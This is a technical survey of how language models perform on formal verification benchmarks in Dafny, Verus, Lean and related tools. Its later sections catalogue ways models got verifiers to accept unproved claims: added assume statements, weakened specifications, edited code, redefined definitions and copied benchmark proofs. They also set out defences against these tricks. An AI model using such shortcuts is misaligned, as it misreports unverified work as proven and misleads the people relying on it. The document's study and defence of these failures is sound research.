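A script that tried three standard Rocq tactics proved 7 theorems. The models together proved 15, including 11 that the script missed, but they proved no theorem whose human-written proof was longer than ten lines.

This is weak evidence about what open models can do. Qwen's score mostly reflects the token limit, and no model had the chance to correct a syntax error. The study also included no commercial model, so it can't measure the gap between open and commercial models.

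The agent tests on CLEVER are more informative, because Kimi K2.5 used the same Lean tools as the two commercial models. It proved 68% of the sound problems, while they each proved about 90%. Goedel-Code-Prover is also small enough to run locally, but it was trained on about 430,000 examples that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash helped produce. AutoReal-Prover needed no commercial model even for training, since an open 7-billion-parameter model wrote the explanations. But it relied on years of human work for the seL4 proofs it was trained on and the lemmas in its prompts.

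## How do success rates compare across Dafny, Verus, F* and Lean?

Success rates from separate studies can't be used to rank these languages, because the studies used different tasks. Two benchmarks test models on similar tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Models do best in Dafny on both, but neither benchmark shows how much of that lead comes from the language.

### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The paper uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write both code and a proof that the code meets a given formal specification.

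The tasks came from existing verification benchmarks, collections of Python programming problems, and the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The researchers also wrote 62 Dafny tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography relies on. They deleted any existing code and proofs, and a language model wrote formal specifications for the Python problems.

A model then translated specifications between the three languages, using the target checker's error messages to correct its output. The researchers also asked a model to judge whether each translation kept the original preconditions and postconditions. After these and other checks, 10,868 tasks remained. The researchers report 4,006 of them separately because they exist only in Lean and have weaker specifications. That leaves between 2,166 and 2,361 tasks per language.

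Nine models worked on the tasks, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had one attempt and four repairs based on the checker's errors, or nine repairs for the large-number tasks. These were the results in September 2025:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of the nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

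The first row has the widely quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27%, but someone using a single model should have expected the rates in the second row. The models usually wrote the code without trouble and failed on the proof. Longer solutions failed more often. In a separate test on 157 tasks, adding a plain-English description of the program made no significant difference.

Bursuc and colleagues also reran DafnyBench, an older benchmark of 782 Dafny programs. The model receives finished code with the annotations removed and only has to restore what the verifier needs. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 68%. In the rerun just over a year later, in 2025, the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89%. The 96% reported in the paper's abstract is higher because it again counts a program as solved if any of the models solved it.

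Even that comparison has weaknesses. GPT-5 scored only 72%, partly because it repeatedly hit the output length limit. Bakšys and colleagues found that DafnyBench's checking scripts were too weak to stop a solution from changing the statement it had to prove, so some of the counted successes may not prove the original statement.

### Why 82, 44 and 27 do not rank the languages

The results for each source of tasks show how much the totals depend on the mixture. This table counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it:

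| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen (originally in Verus) | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval (Python problems) | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| VERINA (originally in Lean) | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| APPS (Python problems) | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumPy, "triple" format | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| NumPy, simple format | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
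| Large-number arithmetic | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Dafny leads in every row, but Lean beats Verus in two and nearly ties with it in two more. Lean's total is low partly because of the 603 tasks in the "triple" format, which use the notation for Lean's `mvcgen` tactic. That tactic was new in 2025 and hardly appeared in the models' training data. Without those tasks, Verus would score about 40% and Lean about 33%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to 7.

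Translation also changed the tasks. The researchers inspected five successful solutions for each language and source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated. These faults can raise or lower a score. A weak specification is easy to meet, but 49 of the 62 large-number tasks in Lean relied on unfinished definitions, and a model can rarely prove much about a function with no definition.

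A faithful translation can still require more proof in one language than in another. In Verus, for example, the proof of the summing method must also rule out overflow. Bursuc and colleagues give this as one reason for the lower Verus scores, along with the small amount of Verus code available for training. They suspect that Lean's scores were lower because models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics.

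The test procedure probably favoured the solver-backed languages too. These models received Lean's remaining goals at most five times per task, not after every proof step. This limit matters less in Dafny, where Z3 fills in most of the steps. The Dafny and Verus prompts also included sample syntax, while the Lean prompt had no examples of newer tactics such as `grind`.

### The same contracts in three languages

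*AlgoVeri* removes one of these problems by using preconditions and postconditions that mean the same in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Experts in formal methods wrote these specifications by hand for 77 textbook algorithms. The tasks include sorting, heaps, shortest paths and maximum flow.

They are also harder than most earlier tasks, because correctness often depends on a property of a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, stays balanced by colouring each node red or black and keeping the same number of black nodes on every path from the root to a leaf. Proving that one rearrangement of nodes keeps the tree in order is fairly easy, but a proof of the whole insertion has to show that every path still has the same number of black nodes.

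Each model wrote a program and proof, then revised them using the checker's messages. Another model judged whether each accepted program was the algorithm the task had asked for. In this table, the first percentage is the share that the checker accepted, and the second is the share that also passed the judge. The results are from the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference:

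| Model | Runs × rounds of repair | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 41.6 / 30.5 | 7.8 / 6.5 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 × 15 | 32.5 / 29.9 | 13.0 / 13.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
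| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 × 15 | 35.1 / 33.8 | 11.7 / 10.4 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 10 × 15 | 33.8 / 18.2 | 14.3 / 13.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 |

Every model did best in Dafny, but the order of Verus and Lean depended on the model. Gemini 3 Flash solved three times as many tasks in Verus as in Lean, GPT-OSS-120B solved more in Lean, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine in each. With only 77 tasks, each task changes the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

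The second percentages can also mislead, because the judge rejected honest proofs of simpler algorithms as well as solutions that cheated. For example, it rejected a union-find structure (which tracks which items belong to the same group) that met its contract but lacked the usual step that speeds up later searches. GPT-5.3 Codex's results in Lean and Verus are tied only after judging. Before that, it had 18 accepted solutions in Lean and 11 in Verus.

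Even when the contracts match, the work differs between languages. One task is to find the first position in a sorted list with a value of at least some target. The sample Dafny solution needs a loop, three lines of invariants and one assertion. The Verus solution works on 32-bit integers. It also has to repeat in the loop invariant that the list is sorted, convert machine integers into mathematical ones, and prove the assertion in two smaller steps. The Lean solution replaces the loop with a recursive function that returns the position together with a proof that it is correct. The benchmark paper acknowledges that a shared contract can be unnatural in Lean.

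### How models fail in each language

Gemini 3 Flash's errors over 15 rounds of repair followed a different pattern in each language. In Dafny, it fixed most syntax and type errors within the first few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on invariants and assertions. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end, so the model often never reached the proof. In Lean, it kept citing nonexistent lemmas and often misapplied real ones.

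The Verus result therefore reflects the model's knowledge of Verus more than its reasoning. More training data should help with that, as it did when researchers trained a small Qwen model on millions of synthetic Verus programs. In Lean, the model invented lemma names partly because it couldn't search the library in this test, unlike the agents that did so well on CLEVER.

Repair also helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over the 15 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about the third round, and *AlgoVeri* reports that writing fresh solutions with the same budget worked just as well for it. No model did well on graph algorithms, where success rates fell close to zero in all three languages.

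### How much the solver proves by itself

Success in Dafny depends on both the model and Z3. To measure Z3's contribution, Bakšys and colleagues ran Dafny on olympiad and other mathematics problems from their translated benchmark, with empty proofs instead of model-written ones. Dafny accepted 95 of the 244 test problems (38.9%).

They then gave eight models up to four attempts at each problem, with three corrections per attempt. The totals include the problems that need no proof, so the table also shows what each model added:

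| Model (2026 test) | Problems solved | Beyond the empty proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 153 (62.7%) | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 136 (55.7%) | 41 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 119 (48.8%) | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 107 (43.9%) | 12 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 106 (43.4%) | 11 |

GPT-OSS 20B's 43.4% success rate overstates its ability to write proofs because it includes problems the solver can verify on its own. Of the 149 problems that needed a proof, GPT-OSS 20B solved only 7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39%. Other Dafny benchmarks may contain a similar share of tasks that need little or no help from the model, but few report that share.

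Lean also has strong automation. Its `grind` tactic, used by itself, proved 79 of the same 244 problems (32.4%). Both tools proved 67, only Dafny proved another 28, and only `grind` proved another 12. The gap between Dafny and Lean is much smaller here than in either programming benchmark. These are mathematics problems without loops or memory, so the result may not apply to programs. But it suggests that Lean did poorly in 2025 partly because models couldn't use its newer automation.

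With the best available systems, the order on these problems reverses. Bakšys and colleagues report a best result of 62.7% in Dafny and cite 99.2% in Lean for HILBERT, a system that coordinates several components to search for proofs. HILBERT had advantages unrelated to Lean's logic, including far more computing. It could also draw on Mathlib's two million lines, whereas the Dafny models had a support library of 938 lines and often confused Dafny's syntax with Lean's. So a higher success rate can come from a better library, more training data or a longer search as easily as from a better language.

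### Did Goedel-Code-Prover close the gap?

Li and colleagues report that Goedel-Code-Prover, which splits theorems into lemmas before proving them, solved 62.3% of AlgoVeri's tasks in Lean, 22 percentage points more than Gemini 3 Flash solved in Dafny. They conclude that working step by step with the proof assistant can make Lean competitive.

However, Gemini 3 Flash had to write each program as well as its proof, while Goedel-Code-Prover only had to prove finished programs correct. GPT-5.2 had written those programs, and the researchers had checked them by hand. Goedel-Code-Prover also had a much larger budget, with up to 32 runs per task and up to 128 rounds in each stage of a run. Gemini had a single run with 15 rounds of repair. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the computing budgets.

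In one respect, the 62.3% understates what Goedel-Code-Prover can do. Random testing found counterexamples to 14 of the 77 statements, so no sound system could have proved them. Goedel-Code-Prover proved 48 of the other 63, or 76%.

The language can't explain the improvement, because the weaker baselines also used Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex made up to 128 attempts at a complete proof for each of the same tasks and solved less than 20% of them. The search method accounts for much of the difference, since GPT-OSS-120B more than doubled its score on VERINA with the same method and no extra training. This gain is comparable to the gap in success rates between Dafny and Lean.

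Researchers would need to run the same search in Dafny to learn whether the gap has closed. Dafny has lemmas too, so a system could split its proofs similarly and let Z3 handle the smaller pieces. Li and colleagues haven't tried this. For now, their result shows that a specialised system with a large budget can do better in Lean than a general-purpose model with a small budget in Dafny, on a somewhat easier task.

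CLEVER provides another check, because the vericoding benchmark used CLEVER's specifications for its HumanEval row in Lean. In 2025, nine models together solved 8.1% of them. In 2026, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65%, although some of those proofs satisfied faulty specifications. The language and nearly all the tasks were the same, so the newer model and its freedom to search libraries and respond to errors must explain most of the rise. I therefore read the 2025 Lean scores mainly as evidence about that year's models and test procedures.

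### When the model must write the theorem too

In all these comparisons, the model received a formal specification. In ordinary work, someone has to write it first. *VERINA* (2025) scored code, specifications and proofs separately. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder version of the full task, in which the model must write a specification equivalent to a hidden one and then a program that provably meets the hidden specification. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had completed both parts for only one of CLEVER's 161 problems. The much higher CLEVER scores from 2026 are for the second part only.

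VeriBench starts even earlier. An agent receives a Python program with its description and tests, and has to produce a Lean version, tests, theorems and proofs. The preprint contains 884 tasks, including standard library functions, classical algorithms and security examples. (The *VeriBench* entry in the ICML programme describes a smaller version with 452.)

The main score for an agent is the cube root of a product of three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the file passes Lean's type checker, whether the theorems have complete proofs, and how well the theorems match ones prepared by human curators. As an invented example, a file that passes the type checker, has complete proofs for half its theorems and scores 0.1 for the match would get

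(1 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.37.

The ordinary average would be 0.53. Multiplying the numbers means that strong results on two parts can't hide a failure on the third.

Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and Leanstral v2 scored 0.10. These scores aren't percentages of tasks solved. Every file from Codex and Claude Code passed the type checker, but their match with the curators' theorems was no higher than 0.105. Miranda and colleagues conclude that choosing the right theorem is at least as hard for these agents as proving it.

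This conclusion depends on Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgement of whether two theorems are equivalent. In a related check, a different model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.61). An agent could also get a low score for stating a useful theorem that the curators hadn't chosen. VeriBench's main track has no Dafny or Verus version, so it can't show whether specifications are easier for models to write in those languages.

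### F* and the newest models

None of these benchmarks has a score for F*, so it can't yet be ranked against Dafny, Verus and Lean. Saikat Chakraborty and colleagues tested models on existing F* code in 2024, but their tasks had no counterparts in the other three languages. F* can express AlgoVeri's preconditions and postconditions, so researchers could create an F* version of that benchmark.

The two benchmarks that cover three languages are also getting old. The vericoding results stop at models from 2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex is the newest model in AlgoVeri's results. Scores on other tasks have risen quickly since their first tests:

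| Tasks | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (Dafny) | 68%, Claude 3 Opus, June 2024 | 89%, Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 |
| CLEVER programs (Lean) | 8%, nine models combined, 2025 | 65%, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, 2026 |
| VERINA proofs (Lean) | 5%, o3, 2025 | all 189 proved or disproved, EasyProver with Fable 5, 2026 |
| AlgoVeri (Lean) | 8%, Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | 62%, Goedel-Code-Prover with programs supplied, 2026 |

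The two columns often differ in method as well as model, so the table doesn't measure progress in models alone. It does show that a low Lean score from 2025 is a poor guide to what Lean systems can do now. Scores rose most on VERINA, but small exercises no longer distinguish the best systems.

An up-to-date comparison would give the same agent AlgoVeri's tasks in every language, with equal budgets and access to each language's libraries. My guess is that Dafny would still lead on short programs, where Z3 can prove so much automatically, but by less than in the published results.

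### What a success is worth

These rates measure how often a checker accepted a model's work. A model that verifies 40 programs in Dafny and 8 in Lean has been more productive in Dafny, but each Lean result requires less trust in the tools.

Dafny's automation raises the success rate because the solver fills in steps that the model would otherwise have to write, but it leaves no proof of those steps. Part of the gap in success rates therefore comes from Lean's requirement for a checkable proof. That part shrinks as kernel-checked automation such as `grind` improves.

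The meaning of a success also depends on the rules of the test. Li and colleagues counted a Lean proof only if it used no axioms beyond the three standard ones, which excludes proofs that rely on compiled evaluation. Across the test and validation sets of the Dafny mathematics benchmark, 201 problems verified with an empty proof, but 59 of them needed a file of definitions whose properties Dafny assumes.

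None of these benchmarks tested whether the checker wrongly accepted any solutions, so they don't show how often a Dafny success is false, or whether a Lean success is false less often. Researchers could begin to find out by checking the accepted Verus solutions with cvc5 and the accepted Lean proofs with an independent kernel.

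## How do models pass verification without proving what was asked?

A success rate is only meaningful if each accepted solution proves the original claim about the original program. Models have produced accepted solutions that don't, by assuming the result, changing the specification or changing the code. These shortcuts don't require a bug in the checker, because the submitted file follows its rules.

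### The shortcuts on the summing program

Suppose someone has swapped the two lines in the loop of `SumTo`, so that each pass adds the old value of i to s and only then raises i. For n = 3 the method returns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 6. A model asked to annotate this method can't succeed honestly, because the postcondition is false. It can still produce a file that Dafny accepts:

| Shortcut | What the model does | What Dafny has then proved |
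|---|---|---|
| assuming the result | adds `assume 2 * s == n * (n + 1)` after the loop | the result is right if it is right |
| changing the specification | weakens the postcondition to `s >= 0` | the result is not negative |
| changing the code | puts the two lines back in order | a different method is correct |

A model can also change the precondition. If `requires 0 <= n` becomes `requires n == 0`, the faulty method is correct for the only input the precondition still allows.

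Putting the lines back in order fixes the program, and someone who had asked for working code would welcome that. But if the faulty version is already in use, its owner has a proof about a different program and may believe it covers the one that is running.

### What the escape hatches are for

Assuming the result requires an escape hatch, a construct that makes the checker accept a claim without proof. Verifiers need them because programs depend on hardware and outside libraries that the verifier can't examine, and because people have to leave gaps while they work on a proof. These are the main ones:

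| Tool | Construct | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume` | stands in for a fact the developer hasn't proved yet |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` | marks an unproved declaration as a deliberate assumption |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | skips one declaration, for example while working on another |
| Dafny | `{:extern}` | connects the program to code in another language |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | stand in for one fact, or for the whole current goal |
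| Verus | `external_body` | gives a contract to a function whose body Verus can't check |
| Verus | `axiom` | states a lemma without proof |
| F* | `assume`, `admit` | fill gaps in an unfinished proof, or declare outside code |
| Lean | `sorry` | fills a gap in an unfinished proof |
| Lean | `axiom` | adds a new assumption to the logic |
| Lean | `implemented_by` | runs faster code in place of a definition |

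By default, Verus counts a function as verified even if its proof contains assumptions. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a Rust doubly linked list, in which each element records both of its neighbours. The number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11 over four rounds. For the final version, Verus reported 45 items verified and no errors, although the 11 remaining assumptions were unproved. All 11 concerned the connection between following the links one by one and treating the list as a mathematical sequence.

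Antoneac and colleagues then wrote reusable instructions for coding agents and tried them on three implementations of such lists:

| List implementation | Model and setting | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| array positions | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
| array positions | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| array positions | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
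| array positions | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

Each row is a single run, and the models ran at different effort settings, so the table isn't a sound basis for ranking them. The instructions allowed temporary assumptions, so the agents weren't cheating by using them. But the two runs with no assumptions took at least four times as long as the Codex run and produced at least 2.5 times as much text, which gives an agent under pressure to finish a reason to leave assumptions in.

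The counts also don't show how much each assumption covers. In the run with 18 `assume` statements, Verus never checked the body of `link`, the function that creates the list's structure by joining two items. For Rust's standard list, the agent assumed the contract of every operation that touches a pointer, so that verification couldn't have revealed a bug in the list itself.

### Changed specifications and changed code

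Altered specifications were the most common form of cheating in the project that trained a small Qwen model on millions of synthetic Verus programs. In an example from an appendix to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, a lemma had to show that a set containing exactly the natural numbers below `n` is finite and has `n` members. The model deleted the word `ensures`, so these two conclusions became part of the list of preconditions above them, and the lemma had nothing left to prove.

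Added assumptions were also common, and some outputs contained endless loops. In one, the model placed such a loop just before a function returned. Verus accepted the function's postcondition because the function could never return. Verus has since begun to require a termination measure for every loop.

The researchers found that smaller models were especially prone to this kind of cheating. They also warn that training without a filter makes the problem worse, because the next version of the model learns to imitate every accepted cheat.

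Changes to the code can be harder to notice. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a loop that rearranges an array using a counter b, which starts at a + 1 and should run up to n. If a equals n, b starts at n + 1, so the obvious invariant b ≤ n is false on entry. The correct solution leaves the code unchanged and uses an invariant that allows b to reach n + 1. The model instead changed b's starting value to a, which made its simpler invariant hold.

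A change like this may be accidental, but its effect on the proof is the same either way. Invariants and assertions belong in many different places, so models usually rewrite the whole program to add them, and any rewrite can alter a line of the original code.

Banerjee and colleagues say that such changes inflated earlier success rates on Dafny benchmarks, but don't measure by how much. For Verus, 12% of GPT-4o's candidates in the AutoVerus tests used one of the three shortcuts.

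Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, provide figures for newer models. They gave eleven models three attempts at each of the 150 small programs from the AutoVerus tests, and later examined the tasks that a model had failed on all three attempts. Some of those failed attempts had passed Verus, but only because the model had edited the task's code or specification:

| Model | Failed attempts examined | Verified only after a forbidden edit |
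|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 66 | 27% |
| Grok-4.5 | 21 | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 114 | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 87 | 6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 63 | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 318 | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 324 | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol-pro, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 together | 21 | 0% |

These percentages are shares of failures, so they are larger than the rates across all attempts. GPT-5.6-terra's 27% is about 18 of its 450 attempts, or 4%. The true rate may be higher, because the table leaves out tasks that the model solved on another attempt.

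The weakest models rarely appeared to cheat, mainly because they rarely wrote anything that Verus accepted. More than two thirds of gpt-oss-120b's failed attempts ended in syntax errors. The three strongest models made no forbidden edits among their failures, but they had only 21 failures in total, so this is weak evidence that they don't cheat.

The same models also tried to prove properties of distributed systems, which Strelbytska and colleagues had translated from the specification language TLA+ into Verus. Only about 5 of the 924 failed attempts on those tasks had verified after a forbidden edit. The tasks are much longer and harder, which may explain some of the difference, but the format also gave the models little opportunity to tamper. Each model returned a complete file for the small programs, whereas for the translated systems it returned only the body of one empty proof function,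 which a script inserted into the original file.

None of these studies tested F*.

### Comparing the submission with the original

When a model has to return a whole file, a separate program can check that it has solved the original task. For `SumTo`, the check would go like this:

1. Parse the original and the submission into syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and ignore its layout.
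2. Remove the invariants, assertions, lemma calls and termination measures from both trees.
3. Compare what remains: the method's name and parameters, the `requires` and `ensures` lines, the assignments and the loop.
4. Compare the definitions of any functions that the specification mentions.
5. Search the added text for escape hatches, and reject any that the original didn't contain.
6. Run the verifier.

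Step 3 catches the weakened postcondition and the reordered lines, and step 5 catches the assumption. The VeruSyn researchers compare specifications using fingerprints. Their program computes a short code for each symbol in a specification, then combines these into one code for each function's specification. Replacing `==` with `>=` in the `ensures` line would change that code.

Step 4 matters because a specification's meaning can change while its text stays the same. The postcondition of the Verus summing loop requires it to return `triangle(n)`. If a model left that line alone but redefined `triangle` as zero, the proof would no longer show that the loop computes the sum. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore also compare the bodies of specification functions. Their check lets a model add lemmas and definitions, but not delete or alter existing ones.

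Using the verifier's own parser for the first two steps avoids some errors that text searches cause. The cruder method originally used to remove annotations from DafnyBench deleted only the first line of an invariant in one case. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the benchmark's 782 programs didn't compile because of such errors, and repaired them with their parser-based tool. With their strict comparison switched on and hints about common proof steps added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still verified 86% of DafnyBench.

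Step 5 needs more care in a large project, because the original code may contain legitimate assumptions about hardware or libraries. Strelbytska and colleagues reject only new assumptions. *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark built from existing Verus projects, instead identifies the functions the target depends on, including any the agent added, and allows no `assume` or `admit` in them. This catches an assumption in a helper lemma some distance from the theorem. *SeVerus* also requires the executable code to match the original byte for byte.

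### Keeping the check out of the agent's hands

Instructions alone are a weak defence against cheating. The prompt in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of proof tasks from real Rust systems, forbids changes to the code and specifications and any use of `assume` or `admit`. It also requires the agent to run a cheat checker before it finishes and to undo any illegal changes. An agent that follows these instructions can catch its own mistakes, but somebody still has to rerun the checker afterwards in case the agent didn't follow them.

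Strelbytska and colleagues use ordinary file permissions to prevent an agent from merging its own unchecked proof. In their system for large-scale proof search, the agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them and the program that runs the checks each have a separate computer account. The proof writer can save its work on a development branch, but only the checking program can merge it into the main version. That program also records every verdict in a signed log, which the proof writer can read but can't alter.

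None of these checks would reject a proof copied from the internet. In 11 attempts on two projects during a preliminary test for *SeVerus*, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the public repository and copied the proofs that the benchmark had removed. A copied proof is as valid as a new one, so it's good enough for someone who only wants a verified program. But the benchmark then measures how well the model can search the internet, and a published success rate could overstate how well it would do on new software.

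### Axiom reports, text scans and audit commands

Lean and Rocq offer a better test for hidden assumptions than a search through the source text. A text search has to recognise every escape hatch, and programming languages give authors many ways to use a construct without writing its usual name at that spot. Lean's `#print axioms` and Rocq's `Print Assumptions` examine the finished proof, after Lean or Rocq has replaced all such names and abbreviations with what they stand for. They also ignore assumptions that the theorem doesn't use. (For an untrusted Lean file, Comparator is the safer way to make this check.)

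Project Navi's *Axiom Dashboard* shows that all 42 declarations in one mathematical project depend on the same three standard axioms. This means that none of them relies on an unproved lemma, but it doesn't show that the 42 statements are the right ones to prove.

An axiom report doesn't list premises in the theorem's own statement, because they aren't axioms. If a model adds the equation 2 × sum k = k(k + 1) to `sum_eq` as a hypothesis, the proof becomes a single step and the axiom report shows no problem. This is the Lean version of moving a postcondition into the preconditions. The report also wouldn't show that the model had redefined `sum`. Lean users therefore need the structural comparison as much as Dafny users do, and Comparator provides it when the user has fixed the statement and the definitions in advance.

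Agents that write the definitions have more room for such changes. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole verified projects in Lean, describes two cases, neither of which adds an axiom. In one, an agent redefines ≤ so that any specification using it is true whatever the program computes. In the other, an agent defines the required function as a copy of the specification's answer and attaches the real algorithm through `implemented_by`. The theorem is then true of the definition, but nothing is proved about the algorithm that runs.

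*Vero* uses fixed rules to flag suspicious declarations of the first sort, and a language model then judges whether each is legitimate. A separate fixed check looks for functions whose logical definition does not match the code that runs. Another stage of screening rejected 368 results, most often in projects that involve large but finite sets of cases, including 67 in a text encoder called base58. A Lean benchmark may therefore need judgements about meaning that a kernel cannot make.

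Fixing more of the theorem before the agent starts can reduce the need for such judgements. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), agents prove in Lean that programs for graphics processors match a reference version. People write the model of the processor and the task's premises in advance, such as the premise that the program's inputs occupy separate areas of memory. The agent can't assume that the program's threads never interfere with each other, and has to prove it for each program. *LARK* verified nine of ten programs taken from widely used software and rejected the tenth because two threads really could interfere. Each result also comes with a list of the assumptions and a proof that the premises can hold for every permitted input.

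The SMT-backed tools also have audit commands, which narrow the gap. Dafny's reference manual describes `dafny audit`, which reports `assume` statements, lemmas without a proof, declarations that the verifier skips, contracts on outside code and methods that may run forever. According to Debian's manual page for Dafny 2.3.0, an older, stricter option treated every assumption as an assertion, so the version of `SumTo` that assumes its own result would fail. Verus's `--no-cheating` option rejects assumptions and unchecked function bodies, and F* can report each use of its escape hatches with `--report_assumes`.

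These commands work on the verifier's own representation of the program, so they are harder to evade than a text search by an outside script. But they list or reject assumptions wherever they occur, whereas Lean's report covers exactly those that one theorem uses. This matters most in a large project with many legitimate assumptions, where the reader has to work out which ones affect a given result. The SMT audits also omit the background axioms that the verifier sends to the solver. Like Lean's axiom report, they examine only the file they receive, so they can't show that its specification differs from the original.

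### Giving the model an honest way out

When the claim is false, as with the faulty `SumTo`, a model that must return a verified file can succeed only by cheating, so it should be able to report the problem instead. Antoneac and colleagues instruct their agents to report a bug with a concrete counterexample and never to weaken a specification to hide it.

This option gives models a new shortcut, which is to declare a hard theorem false to avoid proving it. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore have a second agent examine every such claim. In one case the task was to prove that a group of computers never elects two leaders in the same term. The proof writer refused and described a ten-step run that ended with two leaders. The reviewer retraced the run and found that the system's rules didn't allow the first step.

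The first agent was sent back to work and proved the theorem in one more round. It showed that a mistake in the system's description prevented any computer in a group of two or more from even becoming a candidate. The agent hadn't changed anything or added any assumptions, so the proof would pass every check described here, but we learn nothing useful about elections from it.

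## Can a checker tell when a specification is too weak?

The leader-election proof passed because Verus, like Dafny and Lean, can't check whether a specification matches what somebody wanted. A specification can be too weak even if no model has tampered with it.

Sorting is the standard example. This Dafny method promises only that its output is in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
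  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts it, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. Adding conditions helps only gradually, as the input [3, 1, 1] shows:

| The output must be | A wrong output that still qualifies |
|---|---|
| ordered | [] |
| ordered, and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| ordered, as long as the input, and made of the same values | [1, 3, 3] |
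| ordered, and a permutation of the input | none |

In Dafny the permutation condition is `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires every value to occur equally often in both lists. Whoever adds it has to know that sorting means rearranging. But each of the three weaker specifications also allows several outputs for the same input, a fault that a program can detect without knowing anything about sorting.

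### Proving that only one output is allowed

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, test for this fault with a harness, a small method that calls the original twice on equal inputs. For sorting it would look like this:

```
method SortCheck(a1: seq<int>, a2: seq<int>)
  returns (b1: seq<int>, b2: seq<int>)
  requires a1 == a2
  ensures b1 == b2
{
  b1 := Sort(a1);
  b2 := Sort(a2);
}
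```

Dafny, like Verus, checks a call using only the called method's contract, so it can prove `b1 == b2` only if the contract allows at most one output. If the contract only requires the output to be ordered, `b1` could be `[]` and `b2` could be `[3]`, so the proof fails. With the permutation condition, the two outputs must be equal, but Dafny would probably need a lemma proved by induction to verify this.

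*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier form of this test to three older Dafny benchmarks. In DafnySynthesis, 76% of entries passed, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. An entry can fail without being weak, because Dafny may not find the proof. Silva and colleagues ran the earlier test on 587 specifications that do allow only one output, and it confirmed 453.

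DafnyCert therefore also looks for a certificate of weakness, which is a second program that Dafny verifies against the same contract, together with an input on which the two programs give different results. One method in the VeriEquivBench collection counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462. Dafny also verifies DafnyCert's alternative, which always returns 0.

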